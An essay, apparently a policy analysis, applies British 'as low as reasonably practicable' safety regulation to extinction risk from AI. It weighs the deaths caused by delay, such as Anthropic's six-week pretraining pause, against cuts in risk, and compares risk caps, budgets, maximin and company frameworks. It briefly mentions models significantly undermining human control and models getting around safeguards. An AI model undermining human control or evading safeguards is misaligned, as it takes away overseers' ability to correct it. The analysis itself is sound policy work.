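Both papers compare using AI with doing without it, whereas a safety inspector asks whether the developer should adopt one more safeguard first. Someone who would accept a 5% risk in exchange for AI has no reason to accept it if a year's work would cut it to 1%. Jones recognises this and says it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk further before applying his limits. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. After a correction to the code in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

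The more weight people give to the future, the more it matters whether a safeguard delays AI or gives it up. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, which concerns delay, giving the future more weight favours more caution. But in Jones's model, when AI halves mortality, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk to about 91%, because abstaining would deny longer lives to every later generation. A safeguard that permanently bans a technology therefore needs a much stronger justification than one that postpones it.

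### Would AI prevent other catastrophes?

Delay could also lead to deaths by prolonging other dangers. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could help countries avoid war and defend against new biological weapons, and he expects the risk from technologies other than AI to grow. If he is right, refusing AI could also end in extinction.

Ord estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with AI accounting for about ten percentage points and everything else for nearly seven. If AI ended all those other dangers the moment it arrived, a six-week delay would add about a 1 in 13,000 chance of catastrophe, equivalent to roughly 630,000 deaths.

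That is an upper limit, because no system could end every danger at once. Growiec and Prettner also point out that AI might increase the other risks, by designing deadly pathogens or making nuclear war more likely. They think humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years on average if it faced only natural hazards, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that time by a factor of ten or a hundred. They expect AI without guaranteed safety to shorten it to decades.

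Even on Ord's figures, accepting a 10% risk from AI to remove a 7% risk from other sources would not be worthwhile over the coming century. It could be worthwhile over several centuries if AI kept the other risks low permanently. But that is a reason to build AI eventually, and if a few more years of work would make it much safer, the delay would add little to the other risks.

Any risk that delay adds reduces Δp, just as it does when a rule moves work to a less careful company abroad.

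### A delay of six weeks

In a real example of the argument, the AI developer Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

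About 7 million people die in six weeks. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a tenth of such deaths, and that the delay postpones this by the full six weeks. The delay leads to 700,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. An extinction risk of about 8.5 in 100,000, or 1 in 11,700, would cause the same number of deaths on average in a population of 8.2 billion. The delay saves lives overall if it cuts the risk by more than that.

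When the lost lives count as part of the sacrifice and the disproportion factor is ten, the delay is compulsory if it cuts the risk by at least 1 in 117,000. If the developer could count only £5 billion of lost profit, as under ONR's present rule, a cut of 1 in 37 million would be enough. Whose losses count therefore changes the threshold about 300-fold, far more than the choice of a disproportion factor between one and ten.

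The figure of 700,000 could be too low or too high. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would prevent much more than a tenth of deaths. Bostrom expects systems just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most patients. The people saved may also be old. If each gained ten years of life, while the average person would lose 40 to extinction, the years lost to the delay would equal those lost in 175,000 deaths from extinction.

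The most doubtful assumption is that one company's delay postpones the benefits of AI by just as long. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate is two to three days, presumably because competitors carry on working (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If the medical benefits are also postponed by two and a half days, the number of lives lost to the delay falls to about 42,500.

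| Assumptions | Lives lost to the delay | Cut in risk that breaks even | Cut that makes it compulsory at a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, a tenth of deaths preventable | 700,000 | 1 in 11,700 | 1 in 117,000 |
| Six weeks, half of deaths preventable | 3.5 million | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Six weeks, a tenth preventable, ten extra years each | Equivalent to 175,000 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 470,000 |
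| Two and a half days, a tenth preventable | 42,500 | 1 in 193,000 | 1 in 1.9 million |

The last row may be a weaker defence of the delay than it looks, because the gain in safety may shrink along with the loss of life. If dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, the world has only two or three more days to prepare. If both shrink in proportion, the balance between them stays the same, and the length of the delay matters less than how much safer AI becomes with each extra day.

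If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, each day of delay leads to 17,000 more deaths. Delay still saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and probably an international agreement. Suppose the risk is 5% and ten years of work would remove it steadily, by 0.5 points a year. The full ten years would then be worthwhile, even if AI could prevent half of all deaths, which would raise the break-even rate to 0.38 points. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, as Bostrom assumes, the break-even rate would be over 0.7 points, and the ten-year delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

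The delay may make Anthropic's own models safer however long it holds back the rest of the industry. Better protection against theft, for example, makes its next model safer whatever its competitors do. But Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that waits much longer than that could lose its lead to a less careful one, which would offset some or all of the gain in safety.

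### Should the factor still favour safety?

A factor of ten can require a safeguard that causes more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the six-week delay would cause 700,000 deaths and cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 50,000, which saves 164,000 lives on average. The deaths are 4.3 times the lives saved, which is less than ten, so the delay is compulsory even though about 536,000 more people would die on average. Lord Justice Asquith weighed a risk to life against "money, time or trouble", and his reasons for favouring safety do not obviously apply when the sacrifice is also human life.

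British practice has a closer precedent in clearing out old nuclear plants, which can temporarily increase the danger. ONR expects the operator to compare the extra risk from the work with the risk of doing nothing, and its guidance on this does not mention a factor in favour of either. The same approach would put the deaths from delay on the risk side of the formula. A developer could then refuse a delay if

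C > DF × V × (Δp × N − D)

where C is the cost in money, V is the VPF, N is the number of people alive and D is the number of deaths that the delay causes. The factor then multiplies only the net number of lives saved. If the delay cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, it saves 820,000 lives and costs 700,000. The net gain of 120,000 lives is worth £272 billion, and at a factor of ten the developer must accept the delay unless it would cost more than £2.7 trillion. If the delay would cost more lives than it saved, the bracket is negative and no factor can make it compulsory.

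One argument for still leaning towards safety is that a developer that releases a dangerous system would be responsible for the deaths it caused, whereas it did not cause the diseases that a delay leaves uncured. This is a good reason for the law to treat the two harms differently in setting a company's duties. It is less persuasive for a government, which also has responsibilities to the sick.

Humanity can also end a delay but cannot reverse an extinction, although the delay is just as permanent for a patient who dies during it. The further permanent loss from extinction is humanity's future, which belongs in L. Even a small allowance for that loss would outweigh most delays. If extinction were twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the six-week delay would break even at 1 in 23,400 instead of 1 in 11,700.

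Many people feel that a 10% chance of everyone dying is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones treats the two as equal, because each person's chance of dying is the same, but accepts that this instinct could justify lower limits on risk. The surveys of transport passengers give little support for a large premium of this kind, and a factor of ten in favour of safety would do the most harm to people who are already old or ill. If a regulator counts deaths from delay at all, a factor close to one is easier to defend when weighing lives against lives, with the higher factor kept for weighing money against lives. The developer should then have to support its estimate of those deaths with evidence as good as the regulator would demand for the safeguard's benefit, because a developer can easily promise future cures.

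## What rules would keep the test usable for catastrophic AI risk?

A regulator could choose from several rules that fall between a disproportion factor of ten and an absolute ban. It could cap the factor, set a much higher factor for extinction, limit the total risk, or plan for the worst case when nobody knows the odds. Each rule needs a way to exclude invented dangers, and British law already has one.

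### Which risks count

ONR expects duty-holders to assess only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their control or influence. The "mere possibility" of harm is enough, even if the harm has not happened, provided a reasonable person could foresee it.

ONR cites two Court of Appeal decisions. In 1993 the court upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees, whose cooling system contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors did not have to show that any passer-by had breathed in the bacteria, because the possibility of the bacteria escaping was itself a risk. The 2011 case, *R v Tangerine Confectionery*, concerned a worker who died in a sweet-making machine. The court held that foreseeability helps to show whether a risk exists, but that prosecutors need not prove the employer could have foreseen the particular accident.

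On that approach, a developer could not defend itself by pointing out that AI has never caused an extinction, or that nobody can describe exactly how it would. It would also struggle to call the danger unforeseeable if its own policies discuss it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks that include existential threats. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a level of ability at which Google could not, without further safeguards, rule out a model significantly undermining human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which is close to the British wording. But the maker of a small translation program could reasonably say that its product poses no foreseeable risk of extinction.

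Precaution has its own threshold. Under SPC/Permissioning/39, the withdrawn circular for major-hazard sites, HSE told inspectors to invoke the precautionary principle when two conditions held:

- They had good reason, from empirical evidence or a "plausible causal hypothesis", to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it was unlikely.
- The science was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out the safeguard with confidence.

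The first condition excludes campaigners whose only argument is that nobody can disprove a story. The second limits how much spending precaution can justify. Suppose experts agree only that a safeguard would cut the chance of extinction by somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. With 8.2 billion people, £2 million a life and a factor of ten, the most a developer must spend is between £1.64 billion and £16.4 trillion. A £1 billion safeguard costs less than the bottom of that range, so the regulator can justify it without relying on precaution. A £1 trillion safeguard falls within the range, so an inspector could invoke the precautionary principle. A £20 trillion safeguard costs more than the top of the range, so the developer can refuse it.

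The circular does not specify how much a duty-holder must do once an inspector invokes the principle. Elsewhere it expects duty-holders facing large uncertainty to take measures that seem reasonable at first sight, and few people would say that of spending £1 trillion. The clause is therefore better at preventing a developer from using uncertainty as an excuse than at determining how much the developer must spend.

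### Three safeguards under each rule

Suppose a developer is considering three safeguards, each of which would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. On the same assumptions, each is worth £16.4 billion. They cost £1 billion, £100 billion and £1 trillion, or about 0.06, 6.1 and 61 times the benefit. The costs and the cuts in risk all cover one year, so that the results can be compared with yearly risk limits.

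| Rule | £1 billion | £100 billion | £1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of one | Must adopt | May refuse | May refuse |
| Factor capped at ten | Must adopt | Must adopt | May refuse |
| Factor of 100 for extinction | Must adopt | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 a year; risk is 1 in 2,000 | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Same limit; risk is 1 in 20,000, with a factor of ten | Must adopt | Must adopt | May refuse |
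| Total risk budget, exceeded by one in a million | Must adopt | May refuse | May refuse |
| Total risk budget, not exceeded | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |
| Maximin | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Unbounded factor | Must adopt | Must adopt | Must adopt |

All the rules that use a factor give the same answer for the £1 billion safeguard. Their answers differ for the £100 billion safeguard only if the factor could be below about six, and for the £1 trillion safeguard only if it could be above 61. The other rules can give quite different answers because they depend on how much risk remains or how bad the worst outcome is.

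### A cap or a higher factor

A cap of ten is the easiest rule to administer. The developer knows it need never spend more than £164 billion on a one-in-a-million cut, and a regulator can't raise the figure after an alarming headline. But with the factor fixed, any dispute will be about the size of the cut. If the developer's engineers decide that the £100 billion safeguard would cut the risk by 1 in 2 million rather than 1 in a million, a difference nobody can measure, its cost becomes 12 times its benefit and the developer may refuse it. HSE applied its factors only where the analysis used cautious best estimates and the costs were realistic, and a cap for AI would need the same conditions.

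A factor of 100 would make the £1 trillion safeguard compulsory but still let a developer refuse one that cost £2 trillion. But no British guidance supports a factor that high, and a regulator that chose it because extinction is so severe would count severity twice.

The regulator could reach the same result more openly by changing the loss, L. At a factor of ten, the £1 trillion safeguard becomes compulsory if extinction is at least 6.1 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. A regulator that thinks the loss of future generations makes extinction that bad can say so, and others can dispute it. Counting all future generations at the 1.5% discount rate that HM Treasury used to apply to health would multiply the loss by only about 2.2, which is not enough to make the safeguard compulsory.

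A high factor also means that much smaller cuts in risk justify spending as much as the world can pay. At a factor of 100, a cut of 1 in 18,000 justifies spending a year of world output. For larger cuts, the factor no longer helps decide what a developer should do, so the regulator needs a rule about the total risk.

### A hard limit, with ALARP below it

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that many industries set two risk limits and apply ALARP between them, as the British tolerability framework does. They offer this scheme as one option for AI but do not suggest a disproportion factor, so a regulator that adopted it would still have to choose the factor.

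If the upper limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer of a system with a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 has to cut that risk by 400 in a million. This would take 400 safeguards like the three considered here, which would cost £400 billion at £1 billion each, or more than four years of world output at £1 trillion each. In the second case, the developer would stop rather than pay. Once the risk is below the limit, the developer can refuse the £1 trillion safeguard, which it could never do under an unbounded factor.

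It is hard to know which side of the limit a system is on. Superforecasters and AI risk specialists put the chance of extinction on opposite sides of the British limit for the public. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates too unreliable to decide such cases on their own. They suggest that companies use risk limits mainly to choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. If an estimate exceeded a risk limit, the company might have to run more thorough tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who could have a veto.

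A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy Koessler and colleagues mention is to divide a disaster into steps and have a different assessor estimate the probability of each. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This makes it harder for one person to aim for a convenient result, but small errors still multiply. If all five assessors give half the true probability, the final estimate is 1/32 of the true figure.

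Someone must also choose the limit, and regulators have not agreed on one for ordinary accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the limit, because the public bears the harm. They also think the expected benefits should influence the limit, even if nobody may later use those benefits to excuse a breach.

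### A budget for the total risk

Under a total risk budget, a regulator fixes how much risk all developers together may impose and gives each a share. American rules for rocket launches are a partial precedent. The Federal Aviation Administration used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast for each launch, each allowing an average of 30 casualties per million launches. In 2016 it replaced them with a single limit of 100 per million for all three hazards combined. An operator with almost no toxic gas risk can now accept more risk from debris within the total limit.

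That budget resets with every launch, so the total risk still grows with the number of launches. A budget for extinction would have to cover every developer and every year. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a 9.5% chance of extinction over 1,000 years. At that rate, a total budget of 1% would run out after about a century.

Under a budget, a developer has to buy only enough safeguards to bring its risk within its share. If it exceeds its share by one in a million, the £1 billion safeguard is enough. At two in a million, it also needs the £100 billion safeguard, and at three in a million it must buy all three or withdraw the system. But under the budget alone, a developer already within its share could refuse even the £1 billion safeguard, although the benefit is 16 times the cost. The ALARP duty must therefore still apply to developers within their share, just as it must still apply below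 a hard limit.

No AI company has adopted anything similar. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers mostly judge risks one at a time, and that their criteria for the combined risk are often missing or implicit. Harms as different as cyberattacks, discrimination and loss of trust are hard to add up, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Extinction risks are easier to combine because every route to extinction ends in the same loss, so a regulator can add the small probabilities together.

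A budget would also address a weakness in how companies assess new models. They increasingly look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing. If ten successive models each add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, each looks safe compared with the last, but together they add 1 in 10,000, the entire British limit. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies allow for the systems they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

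Dividing the budget would be the hardest part. Equal shares would reward a company for splitting itself up, and shares based on size would favour today's leading companies. An international budget would also require governments to agree on the shares and to inspect one another's developers.

### Maximin when nobody knows the odds

Unlike all these rules, maximin doesn't need even a rough probability, because it means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Cass Sunstein, who criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle, argues in his 2020 article *Maximin* that the rule is generally a terrible idea for regulators. Guarding against the worst case regardless of its likelihood, he thinks, will usually leave people worse off. But he accepts that maximin may make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign a probability to it. Even then, he sees a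 problem if removing the danger would be very expensive or mean giving up very large gains.

AI might meet the first two conditions, but maximin still doesn't help the developer choose among the three safeguards. Each makes extinction less likely but still possible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without them. The rule therefore gives the developer no reason to spend even £1 billion. The example also assumes that everyone knows how far each safeguard cuts the risk, whereas Sunstein's case for maximin depends on not knowing the probabilities.

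Maximin favours not building the system at all if that would rule out extinction. But if a rival could still build something equally dangerous, extinction is the worst outcome of both options, and maximin again doesn't favour either. The rule is therefore more relevant to governments considering a ban that would bind everyone than to a single developer. Those governments would also have to address Sunstein's concern about large gains, since a permanent ban could mean giving up cures for diseases that will otherwise kill many people now alive.

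For individual safeguards, a regulator could borrow a method from climate planning that Ziosi and colleagues describe, called robust decision making. Instead of settling on one probability, planners test each option against many plausible futures. At a factor of ten, these are the smallest cuts in risk at which the three safeguards pass:

| Cost of safeguard | Smallest cut that makes it compulsory |
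|---|---|
| £1 billion | 1 in 164 million |
| £100 billion | 1 in 1.64 million |
| £1 trillion | 1 in 164,000 |

A regulator could require a safeguard that passes the test in nearly every plausible future and let the developer refuse one that passes only in the most extreme futures. They would then argue about which futures are plausible, which is easier to discuss than whether a safeguard cuts the risk by one in a million or one in two million. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such methods are largely untested for advanced AI.

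### Do current AI rules put a price on safety?

None of the main standards for advanced AI gives a ratio of cost to benefit at which a developer may refuse a safeguard. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies usually use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and refer to costs and benefits only in a limited way. They consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such uncertain and safety-critical decisions, particularly where harms are hard to quantify. British regulators would partly agree, since they do not accept it as the sole argument for leaving out a safeguard. But without a stated rule, the company itself usually decides when it has done enough.

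The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users or models get around. A developer must also explain why it is going ahead. Like a disproportion factor, the margin favours safety when the numbers are uncertain, but it does so by lowering the risk a company may accept rather than raising the amount it must spend. Many company policies don't include a safety margin.

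METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example policy written with the EU's AI Act in mind, including a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. METR does not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore come close to complying with the law without, in METR's view, being safe enough.

**Google** comes closest to a sliding scale. Its framework makes proportionality central to deciding whether a safeguard has done enough, and weighs security against what it calls costs to innovation. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google recommends moderate protection against theft and thinks the cost of anything stronger is probably not justified, because society can adapt and defend itself. For models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, it recommends exceptional security even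 if the costs are substantial. As under the British test, the company should bear a higher cost when the danger is greater. But Google doesn't define "substantial", and says the strongest measures would do little good unless the whole industry adopted them.

Anthropic compares the risks of its models with their benefits, which is a different comparison from the British one. Its policy requires regular reports that explain whether, and why, the company believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". Suppose a model is worth £500 billion to the world and carries a 30 in a million chance of extinction, an expected loss of £492 billion. The benefits exceed the risks, so the model passes without the £1 billion safeguard. Adding the safeguard would leave the world £15.4 billion better off, but this comparison alone does not oblige Anthropic to do so. The policy's one ratio concerning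 cost, a factor of five, describes when AI could replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive price, not how much to spend on safeguards.

Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to a hard limit. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the original version specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026 the company replaced this with plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious industry-wide recommendations that it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.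 It also makes commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. A British duty-holder could not make its legal duty depend on its competitors in this way, although their likely response would affect how much a safeguard reduced total risk.

**OpenAI** sets a standard for the remaining risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For "Critical" capability, it must do the same during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient in practice. The standard sounds stricter than ALARP because it makes no explicit allowance for cost, but "sufficiently" leaves room for OpenAI to consider cost without saying how much weight cost received.

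That standard is now being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first of its models to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already begun to rewrite its framework, and puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. If the monitored computing cost £5 billion a year, the overhead would be £1 billion. At a factor of one, a cut in extinction risk of 1 in 16.4 million would justify that, before counting any cyberattacks the monitoring prevented.

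A company could add the British test to any of these policies without first deciding what preventing extinction is worth. Anthropic already asks external reviewers to recommend ways to reduce risk further, which is much like ONR's question about what more a duty-holder could do. But it does not commit to answering ONR's other question, which is why it shouldn't do those things. For each recommendation it rejected, it could publish the cost, the range of likely cuts in risk and the ratio of cost to benefit. Readers might well agree with a company that refused a safeguard costing 61 times its benefit. A refusal at six times would be much harder to defend, and one at 0.06 times would be indefensible.
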